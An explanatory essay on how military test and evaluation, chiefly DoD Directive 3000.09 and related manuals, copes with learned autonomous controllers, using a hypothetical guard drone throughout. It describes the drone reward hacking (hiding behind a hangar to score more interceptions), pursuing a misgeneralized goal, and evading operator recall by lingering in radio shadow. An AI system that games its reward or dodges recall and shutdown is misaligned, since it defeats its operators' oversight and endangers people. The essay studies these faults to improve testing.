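# How Military Test and Evaluation Handles Goal-Directed Behavior in Autonomous Systems

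## What is goal-directed behavior, and how do armed forces test autonomous systems?

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task without continuous human control. Before an armed force fields one, it puts the system through test and evaluation, which measures whether equipment works, is safe and suits its mission. This process was developed for aircraft, ships and missiles, which mostly fail by breaking down or falling short, as when an engine stalls or a radar misses a target. Software that learns its behavior through training can also fail while steering and aiming with great skill, by bringing about something its designers never intended.

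### How a controller learns

A controller is the part of a system that chooses what the system does next. A learned controller gets its rules for choosing from training rather than from a programmer. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.

A drone guarding a military base, for example, might have a controller that receives observations at each moment, such as camera images, position and remaining fuel. The controller then selects an action, such as turning, climbing, chasing an intruder or returning to base, and a reward function scores the result. The designers might award 10 points for each intruder the drone intercepts and deduct 1 point for each unit of fuel it uses. Each episode simulates one night, and the weather and intruders change between episodes.

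In the notation of Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook with drone networks as a running example, *r* is a reward and *π* is a policy, the rule that links observations to actions. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for a little less. The search begins with a policy that acts almost at random. Over many episodes the training algorithm adjusts the policy's numerical parameters, so that actions which led to high scores become more probable.

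The engineers then stop training, freeze the parameters and load the policy onto the real drone, which receives no rewards in the field. The reward function shaped the policy but is not part of it, so a tester who inspects the finished software will find no line of code that specifies the drone's purpose.

### What counts as goal-directed

For testers, behavior is goal-directed when a system reaches the same outcome by different routes as the obstacles change. Unlike the everyday sense of "goal," this definition does not imply that the system wishes for anything. For example, if the usual path to an intruder is blocked, a drone that merely repeats a memorized path will stop or crash, while a goal-directed drone will go around the obstacle and reach the intruder.

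Biologists use much the same test. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) follow the psychologist William James, who defined intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. They argue that the simplest forms of this capacity require only persistence and plasticity, and they count a household thermostat as an agent. Observers detect such agency by disturbing the system and watching whether it compensates. For AI systems, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call a model's behavior consistent with a goal if the model performs the matching task well in a given setting. Under their definition, the model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it.

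*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) also puts a number on this idea. It scores a policy by how well an observer can predict it by assuming that it optimizes a stated quantity. Suppose the drone repeatedly comes to a fork, with an intruder down one branch. If it picks branches at random, assuming that it heads for intruders doesn't help the observer predict its choices, and the score is 0. If it always takes the intruder's branch, the score is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way choice. If it does so 95% of the time, the score is about 0.71 bits.

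Philosophers have objected that no such number is objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that where no choice affects the outcome, purposeful and random behavior look the same. They also note that the same behavior can fit both narrow and broad goals. The records of a mouse's movements in a maze may fit wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or wanting to end its hunger. The drone's records may likewise fit "intercept intruders" and "intercept intruders at the north gate" equally well. The objection is sound, but it matters less for testing than for philosophy. A tester wants to predict what the drone will do next, and can treat each candidate goal as a hypothesis and build a scenario in which the goals predict different behavior. The objection does rule out a verdict on the drone's goal that holds beyond the scenarios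 somebody has thought to try.

### Four ways for the drone to go wrong

If the camera lens fogs over and the drone flies past an intruder, that is a malfunction. A part or a skill has failed, and the resulting errors don't serve any particular outcome. Cleaning the lens stops them.

Now suppose every part works. In the simulator, many intruders turn back when they see a drone patrolling the fence, and the controller gets no reward for those intruders. Over thousands of episodes, it learns to keep the drone hidden behind a hangar until the intruders have crossed the fence. The drone then catches most of them, so the controller's score goes up even though the base is less safe. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward function while failing to achieve its purpose.

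An emergent objective is an aim that nobody specified but that a trained controller's behavior consistently serves, including in new situations. For example, a drone might be trained only in episodes where intruders come through the north gate. After training, it flies to that gate from any starting point, in any wind and around any obstacle, and stays there even while intruders climb the south fence. This consistency under changed conditions distinguishes an emergent objective from a malfunction.

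The fourth case is operator circumvention, which is behavior that makes an operator's command, veto or shutdown less effective because this serves the controller's objective. An operator can radio the drone to come home, which ends its chance to earn more points. If radio contact fades behind a certain hill, training episodes that the drone spent there had fewer successful recalls and better scores, so training made that route more likely. A drone that fails to come home because its antenna is broken is not circumventing the operator. It fails everywhere, whereas a circumventing drone drifts behind the hill mainly when there are intruders left to catch.

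The labels can overlap. The drone behind the hill may also be reward hacking, since its designers presumably wanted it to obey recalls but never included that in the score. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) applies a similar list of faults to weapons. In one scenario, a system attacks construction sites and fireworks because its task is to reduce the sound of gunfire. The paper's scenarios are hypothetical, like the drone here, so they illustrate what such faults would look like but are not evidence of how often they occur.

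### When a reward can be hacked

Outside the military, reward hacking is well documented. In the best-known case, a simulated boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items and never followed the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite it and supply a formal definition. They compare two reward functions: the true reward, which captures what the designers want, and the proxy reward, which the training algorithm maximizes. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

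J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Here is one night for the drone under two policies, with invented numbers:

| | π: patrol the fence | π′: wait behind the hangar |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders who approach | 6 | 6 |
| Turn back at the sight of the drone | 4 | 0 |
| Intercepted | 2 | 5 |
| Get through to the buildings | 0 | 1 |
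| Fuel units burned | 8 | 3 |
| Proxy reward (10 per interception, minus fuel) | 12 | 47 |
| True reward (minus 1 per intruder who gets through) | 0 | −1 |

Moving from the patrol to the ambush raises the proxy reward from 12 to 47 but lowers the true reward from 0 to −1, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that practically all pairs of reward functions are hackable if one considers every possible policy, including those that choose actions by chance. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward is constant. This is because a policy's value is the sum, over all situations, of the reward in each situation times how often the policy gets into it. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of policies. If two such directions differ, some change in policy increases the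 value under one reward function and decreases it under the other.

The result is strong, but hackability is a weak property. It means only that a harmful step exists, and training may never take it. When the choice of policies is limited, some omissions from a reward also do no harm. In the paper's example, a robot can either clean or leave each of three equally important rooms. A reward for only two of the rooms is still unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

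*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier for testers to apply. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. If human pilots currently guard the base by patrolling the fence, the ambushing drone earns less true reward than they do, so it counts as reward hacking. Someone still has to measure the true reward, here by counting the intruders who get through as well as those the drone catches.

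### A correct reward and a wrong aim

Suppose the designers notice the ambush and fix the reward to penalize every intruder who reaches the buildings. Training can still produce the drone that stays at the north gate. If every simulated intruder uses that gate, "stop the intruders" and "hold the north gate" earn the same score in every episode, and nothing in training favors the first over the second. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but training leaves the goal ambiguous, and the controller pursues the wrong one in new conditions.

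In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated the effect in experiments with game-playing agents. They distinguish the intended objective from the behavioral objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimize. The two can diverge only if training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new environments, and if some proxy tracks the reward during training but diverges from it later. Langosco and colleagues regard both as weak conditions that most real problems meet. Which objective the agent learns then depends on the learning method, which they expect to favor proxies that are simpler to learn or rewarded more often.

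Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task. If a drone cannot fly in the crosswinds at the south fence, its absence from there is not evidence about its aim. The distinction matters because an incompetent drone causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong objective can, as Langosco and colleagues put it, use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

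The two faults also need different remedies and different tests. Better scoring corrects the ambush, and training with intruders from every side corrects the fixation on the gate, but neither remedy fixes the other fault. Testers can detect the ambush in the training simulator if they count the right thing, but they can't detect the fixation on the gate in any test where intruders follow the same pattern as in training.

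### From requirement to fielded system

Many autonomous weapons in service follow hand-written rules, so they cannot have faults that come from training. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats machine learning as optional for autonomy. Its sample ground vehicle combines a learned vision component with route-finding software that may run entirely on hand-written rules. Reward hacking and related faults can therefore affect only part of the field, though that part is growing. Both kinds of system go through the same test process, which has roughly six stages, although the Pentagon now urges programs to overlap them.

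Testing begins with a military service stating what it needs. A program manager, the official who runs the development, has to fund and carry out the testing, and a chief developmental tester chairs the group that writes the master test plan. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), large or otherwise sensitive programs go on an oversight list, and their plans need approval from the offices of the department's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The services approve the plans for other programs themselves.

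The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow or untestable, and that developmental testers have traditionally had little part in writing them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended involving testers as early as the acquisition strategy. If the guard drone were required to "intercept at least four intruders a night", the ambushing drone would pass and the patrolling drone would fail. Engineers separate verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its intended use. Only validation could expose the ambush, because the specification contains the same mistake as the reward.

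The next stage is developmental testing, in which the contractor's engineers and government testers look for faults and check whether the system meets its technical requirements while the design can still change. They test components separately first, then the integrated system. For the drone, they test endurance, detection range, the radio link and the accuracy of the vision software. A reward-hacking controller would pass most of these tests.

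Armed forces also use simulation because they cannot stage every situation with real equipment. The program's test group plans the simulations together with the physical trials. In live, virtual and constructive testing, testers combine real equipment with human-operated simulators and fully simulated forces. Pentagon policy requires each simulation to be verified, validated and accredited for a specific use. This restriction matters for learned controllers because a simulator good enough to judge how the drone handles in wind may be useless for judging how intruders react to seeing it, and that reaction distinguishes the two policies in the table.

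Operational testing assesses whether a system suits its mission when operated by the people who will use it. Each service has an agency for this, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires these agencies to test production-representative equipment with trained operators, against realistic threats and in conditions that include relevant extremes. Programs must complete an initial operational test before full-rate production. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the tests of programs on an oversight list and reports on them independently of the officials buying the systems.

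Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that independent check in 2025 by cutting nearly 100 civilian posts from the director's office, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The cuts also constrain oversight of the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track for rapid fielding that the report describes as a growing area. With fewer staff to check them, weapons can reach troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability and survivability, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Pentagon is also ending its public weapons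 testing reports, so outsiders will see less of the results, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

An official called the milestone decision authority considers the test reports and decides whether a program may move to its next phase. Autonomous weapons covered by DoD Directive 3000.09 need two further reviews by senior leaders, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research under secretary joins them for the first, and the acquisition under secretary joins them for the second.

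After an autonomous weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Software updates also go back through testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. Even a modest update to a learned controller can change its behavior greatly, because retraining produces a new policy even when the airframe and reward function stay the same. The old test results apply to the new policy only as far as testers can show that it behaves like the old one.

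## What do defense directives require testers to look for?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, less likely and less harmful.

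The directive only adds a layer of review for systems above a certain degree of autonomy. As Lawfare points out, it forbids no type of weapon, though many people misread it as a ban. A former official whose office rewrote the text recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups suspected the Pentagon of hoarding killer robots, while many of its own staff thought the policy outlawed autonomous weapons. That confusion was one reason for the rewrite, which *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes as the first major update since 2012.

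### Which drones the rules cover

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A certain formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. An operator who launches the guard drone with orders to stop intruders has therefore not selected a target, and the drone is autonomous. If the operator picks each intruder for the drone to chase, the same drone with the same controller is semi-autonomous.

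Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a case where this line is unclear. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If the swarm uses a learned controller and every tank in its training episodes belonged to the chosen formation, there is also doubt about what it learned to do. "Attack that formation" and "attack tanks" earned the same score in training, so nobody knows which one it learned.

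The treatment of the guard drone depends on its weapons, its targets and its operator, and not on how its controller learned:

| Version of the guard drone | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, follows intruders and reports them | No | No |
| Armed, operator selects each target | Yes | No |
| Armed, selects hostile drones or vehicles itself during a sudden or massed attack on a staffed base, with an operator supervising | Yes | No |
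| Armed, selects human targets itself | Yes | Yes, twice |

The armed versions that are exempt from senior review must still go through the directive's testing. Their program offices must also document why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover the unarmed drone, although it could just as easily learn to hide behind the hangar or fixate on the north gate, and armed guards may act on its reports.

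The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, meaning software that attacks or defends computer networks, along with mines, unguided munitions and anything else that is not a guided or armed weapon system. These exclusions may matter more if autonomy spreads from individual weapons into the networks that connect them, as Tan expects. Those networks would include AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, and Tan finds it unclear where the Pentagon's definitions would place such agents. A planning program with a wrong objective could cause harm through weapons even if the weapons' own controllers work perfectly.

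### What senior officials must verify

At each of the two senior reviews, the Department of Defense gives the officials seven points to verify, which cover these subjects:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown this, and operators have clear controls for switching functions on and off |
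| Time and place | The weapon will keep engagements within the intended limits, stop them, or seek operator input | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly |
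| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine |
| AI principles and law | Plans follow the department's AI principles, and lawyers have done a preliminary review | Use will follow the principles, and lawyers have finished their review |

The early review is the easiest time to catch the ambush, because the reward function may still be a page of equations and nobody has trained the final controller. A reviewer only has to check what reward the drone gets when an intruder sees it and turns back. It gets none, so the designers have given it an incentive to hide.

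That question appears on neither list. The nearest item is the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic". A programmer can print out this logic for a hand-written system, but in a learned controller it is spread across the numerical parameters. The department's AI principles are more useful here because they call for transparent and auditable development methods, which a determined reviewer could cite to demand the reward function.

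The directive offers little help in deciding how much human control is enough, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. Tan notes that American diplomats in 2016 called the vagueness deliberate, since the right level depends on where a weapon operates. The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that there has always been one under the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers attacks without further operator input, and the senior review decides which of those weapons to approve.

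It is also unclear how much practice anyone has with the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, and in 2023 the outlet still could not tell whether any had. Either no program had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the requirement. Tan says Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually qualify for the review.

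In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the duties to test the weapon and to review its legality.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Retraining is a hard case because the directive has no test for when new parameters amount to a new algorithm. If engineers retrained an approved drone that patrolled the fence, using the same code and reward function, and it then behaved like the ambushing drone, a program manager could argue that the algorithm is the same and only the parameters have changed.

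### Emergent behavior and operating states

The testing rules in Section 3 of the directive apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it. Developmental and operational tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", the phrase in the directive that comes closest to describing the faults of a learned controller. The drone's tendency to favor the north gate is a good example, since nobody specified or anticipated it.

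The Department of Defense does not define the phrase in the directive or specify a test method, number of trials or passing grade for it. A 2024 department testing manual defines emergent behavior as unexpected patterns that arise from the interaction of simple components and that nobody explicitly programmed. Nobody explicitly programs the good behavior in a learned controller either, so whether a behavior counts as emergent depends on what testers expected. Testers who expected the drone to patrol would flag the ambush at once, while those who had read only a requirement to intercept four intruders a night might consider it good tactics.

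A program could also comply by describing what the drone does, such as loitering behind the hangar before intercepting. This description is accurate but of little use for prediction. If the testers add that hiding raises the number of interceptions, they can predict that the drone will also hide behind trees and parked trucks or in darkness, and test that prediction. Section 3 does not require them to go beyond the description.

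The directive divides the work of writing requirements in a way that may not help testers. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for a weapon's non-AI elements. For the AI elements, that official works with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on testable requirements for carrying out the AI principles. Those principles include reliability and the avoidance of unintended consequences, but somebody still has to translate them into a statement of what a particular drone should and should not pursue.

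Section 3 is more specific about software changes after initial operational testing. Testers must look for new "operating states", which the department defines as variables or vectors reflecting the status of the system. A state transition matrix characterizes the system's ability to move from one state to another. A simple matrix for the guard drone might look like this:

| From | To standby | To patrol | To intercept | To return |
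|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | yes | no | no |
| Patrol | no | – | yes | yes |
| Intercept | no | yes | – | yes |
| Return | yes | no | no | – |

Suppose a software update lets the drone break off its trip home to chase an intruder. The last row then has a "yes" under "to intercept". The directive may require a new operational test of the whole system after such a change. This rule is sensible for hand-written software, because programmers wrote each state and transition and can list what they changed.

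For a learned controller, the matrix may not show the change that matters. The patrolling drone and the ambushing drone have the same four states and the same transitions, but the ambusher spends its patrol time behind the hangar. The drone that slips behind the hill also passes. Its matrix correctly has a "yes" for the transition from intercept to return, because the drone comes home whenever the recall reaches it. The matrix records that the drone can return, but the fault is how often it goes where the recall can't reach it.

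Testers could fix this by defining finer states and recording how often the drone enters each one. The department's definition allows this, since a vector can include position, fuel and radio signal strength. If a retrained drone spent 30% of its time in radio shadow instead of 5%, testers would notice the change. But 1,000 positions, 10 fuel levels and 10 signal levels would produce 100,000 states and 10 billion entries in the matrix. Testers would have to pick a few states to watch, and they would pick those in radio shadow only if they already suspected a problem there.

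### Reprogramming and shutdown

The directive assumes that some unintended behavior will appear only after fielding. Tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data, and the final senior review must verify that they can do so in time to correct any such behavior.

New data could correct the fixation on the north gate, but correcting the ambush requires a new reward function. The directive's phrase "new input data" does not suggest changing the reward function.

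After either repair, testers must check that the drone's "critical safety features" still work. These probably include collision avoidance, the limits on where it may use force, and the shutdown command. All of them could still work even if the controller switches from patrolling to ambushing.

The AI principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. This is a valuable safeguard because an operator can ground a drone without knowing why it is behaving that way, provided that someone notices the behavior and the command gets through.

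### Would the drone's faults count as failures?

The duties to minimize and test for failures depend on how "failure" is defined. The Department of Defense defines a failure as an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The department's open-ended list of causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

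On a broad reading of the directive, every fault of the guard drone is a failure, because the designers' choice of a bad reward function is a human error and an intruder on the south fence is an unanticipated situation. On a strict reading, the drone at the north gate does not show an "inability", because it can fly to the south fence and catch the intruder but doesn't. Shah and colleagues use exactly this retained ability to tell a wrong aim from incompetence, so the strict reading excludes the cases they consider most important. The words "intended" and "designed" also give different results for the ambush, where the drone does what the reward function was designed to produce but not what the designers intended.

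The department then defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging. This is reasonable, because a weapon that never fires is safe but useless. However, the definition directs attention toward force used against the wrong target and away from failures that involve no force, such as a drone letting an intruder through.

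| Fault | Is it a failure? | When is it an unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambush behind the hangar | Yes by the designers' intention, no by a requirement that counts only interceptions | If waiting until intruders are inside the fence causes unacceptable collateral damage |
| Fixation on the north gate | Yes on a generous reading, once intruders use another route | If the drone attacks a delivery crew because it came through the gate |
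| Hiding from recall behind the hill | Yes, but investigators may record it as lost communications | If the drone strikes someone after the operator has tried to call it off |

The misdiagnosis in the last row is the most troublesome. The list of causes includes lost communications, so an investigator who finds that the recall never arrived can blame the link, and the service would fit a better antenna. If the engineers then retrained the controller with the same reward function, it could learn to use any blind spot that remained.

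Another clause gives testers a clearer standard. Tests must provide confidence that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If the base commander has ruled that the drone may engage only outside the fence, the ambush breaks a written limit on the first night, and testers can report it without working out what goal the controller is pursuing. Explicit limits like this let testers treat some faults in a system's objective as ordinary violations, but only if someone has set the limits in the right place.

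### The operational testing manual leaves out reinforcement learning

The directive requires testing, and DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024), gives more detailed procedures. The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI. The Department of Defense promised to update the manual when test procedures for these types mature, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

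The manual concentrates instead on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "intruder" or "no intruder". Leaving out other kinds of AI was candid, and better than prescribing methods that did not yet exist. But the manual's scope is not entirely consistent, because it excludes generative AI yet tells planners to account for hallucinations, the false or nonsensical output for which generative models are known.

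Because of the exclusion, the manual applies to the guard drone's vision component, which learned from labeled photographs, but not to its controller, which learned by trial and error and decides where to fly and whom to chase. The drone must still pass an operational test, because the directive and the department's general testing instruction both apply to it, but the manual gives testers no procedures for the controller.

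The manual's procedure for supervised learning uses separate data sets. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another. Developers and testers share a third set, which they use to measure what the finished model can do. Testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. It has no examples in common with the other sets, and it must include conditions unlike those in training.

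Testers then compute measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose the independent set holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show an intruder. The vision component flags 120 photographs, and 90 of those show one.

- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 90 / 120 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of the real intruders that it finds: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Accuracy is the share of all photographs that it classifies correctly. It makes 30 false alarms and misses 10 intruders, so 960 / 1,000 = 96%.

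Testers can learn a good deal from these figures about the drone's vision, but nothing about the ambush, because the patrolling drone and the ambushing drone can carry the same vision component and get identical scores.

Scoring the controller in the same way is difficult because a moment of flight, unlike a photograph, has no correct answer to score against. Whether the drone should turn left depends on what happens over the rest of the night. Recordings do not solve this problem. Suppose testers hold back footage from 50 nights on which human pilots patrolled the fence, and most of the intruders saw the drone and turned back. When the testers replay this footage to the ambushing controller, they can see which way it would steer. But the intruders in the footage turn back whatever the controller does, so its hiding appears harmless. The harm comes from how intruders respond to the drone,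 and a fixed dataset cannot include responses to actions that nobody took.

Other techniques in the manual carry over better. In differential testing, testers compare similar implementations and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. The Department of Defense also warns that repeated training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. Engineers could combine these ideas by training five controllers with the same reward function and then sending an intruder over the south fence. If two respond and three stay at the gate, the training did not determine which goal the controllers would learn. This check would probably miss the ambush, because all five controllers would have the same incentive to learn it.

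Combinatorial testing, which tries the possible interactions of chosen inputs, could also expose the fixation on the gate, but only if testers include the intruder's route as an input along with wind, light and fuel.

The manual says testers must also look beyond accuracy and consider how often the system performed unintended tasks and how well users can predict and interpret its actions. Counting unintended tasks is a promising measure if the testers know what the designers intended. Predictability is a weaker measure, because an operator who has watched the drone wait behind the hangar for a month can predict that it will do so again, even if the designers never intended it.

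Testers must also characterize emergent behavior as the system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to the data it encounters. This requirement suits software that keeps learning in the field. But the guard drone's engineers froze its parameters before the test, so its objective has already formed, and the testers' task is to create the conditions that reveal it.

The contract with the developer determines what testers may inspect. Under the manual, test organizations help the program manager write contracts that provide access to the training and validation data, the models with their trained parameters, and the training methods. Its example of a training method is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, such as the size of each adjustment. The manual does not name the reward function, which is consistent with its exclusion of reinforcement learning.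 The list is not exhaustive, so a program manager could ask for the reward function as part of the training methods, but would have to think of it before signing. Testers who have the function can work out on paper that the ambush scores 47 and the patrol 12, while those who don't have to infer the incentive from the drone's behavior.

### Advice and allied rules

The department's 2025 guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems has a weaker legal status than either document because it only recommends practices, whereas directives, instructions and manuals bind the services. A program manager who ignores the guidebook may get a worse weapon and face questions about it, but has broken no rule. Programs can therefore skip a useful method that appears only in a guidebook if they lack the time, money or interest to use it.

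In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a broader binding policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers AI throughout British defense, not only in weapons, so it would apply to an unarmed guard drone, which the American directive excludes. It also requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for how they use AI.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy is more general. It commits members to six principles of responsible use, including governability, which closely resembles its American counterpart. Under this principle, people should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Member states run their own test programs, and the principle does not give them a common procedure.

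### Who enforces the rules?

Under the directive, each service decides which of its own weapons need senior review and submits those that do. A working group of Pentagon officials will advise on that decision, but only when a service asks. The directive specifies no penalty for deciding wrongly.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the main check from outside the services, was already short of staff and expertise after the 2025 cuts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same summer, the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted a defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. It would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive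 adversaries. A law would be harder for a defense secretary to relax than a directive, but it would not provide the staff to do the testing.

The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This modest provision may be the most useful one for faults of objective, because "unintended behavior" is a wider category than "failure" as the directive treats it. The ambushing drone would belong in the repository even if it had met every requirement and struck only real intruders, and data from several bases might show a pattern that data from a single night would not. The bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their target selection. Congress had not settled the matter by the autumn, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military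 Use of AI* was still calling for such provisions.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI in national security, though they may keep some classified.

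The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be steerable, meaning that people can shape how a system works internally so that it pursues the objectives they set. Systems must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The 2023 directive is less explicit about objectives. If the new test methods properly assessed steerability, testers would have to establish what the guard drone's learned controller pursues as well as how many intruders the drone catches. Even a steerable system can be given the wrong objective, as happened when the engineers who built the ambushing drone steered it very effectively toward a score that did not capture what they wanted.

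The memorandum's larger theme is speed, and it directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a hasty update could compress testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He added that adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents, since American forces could lose their bases in an allied country after an accident there. Michael Horowitz, the former official whom the Pentagon had assigned the earlier update, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys, but he thought Congress should legally require human judgment over the use of force.

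Horowitz has a point, because commanders have good reason to reject weapons that don't work, especially when users can see the fault. A drone that crashes soon loses support, but one that intercepts five intruders a night looks successful until somebody notices that another intruder reached the buildings.

Hegseth has also been reorganizing the offices that buy and use these weapons. In mid-2026 he ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to top leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On September 30 he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which aims to fix an acquisition system that lags behind the technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). The command is still being organized, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines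 for that work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Giving one manager authority over many drone programs could help testing, because that manager may notice that several controllers share a fault and could make every contract require access to reward functions. But it could weaken testing if the official responsible for fast delivery also decides how much testing is enough. Congress created the independent test office to keep those jobs separate.

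The case for faster fielding is serious. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link between remote pilots and their drones, and the former official in War on the Rocks concludes that this makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. Defending bases is similarly urgent because cheap attack drones change faster than the Pentagon's usual buying cycle. A spokesperson said the national counter-drone task force refuses to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Troops may die if a guard drone that could protect them spends three more years in testing.

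But weakening Directive 3000.09 would do little for that problem. The directive already exempts from senior review an operator-supervised weapon that defends a staffed base against a sudden or massed drone attack, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for other urgent needs. The delays that Hegseth wants to shorten are in the long approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, which he addressed in guidance reissued in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

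Some checks also take longer than others. An engineer can read a reward function in an afternoon and see how it scores an intruder who turns back, so even a rushed program can look for the ambush. To find the north gate fault, testers have to spend nights on a test range sending intruders over every other part of the fence, and range time is among the first things a program cuts when its schedule is compressed.

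## Can a legal review of a weapon detect the wrong objective?

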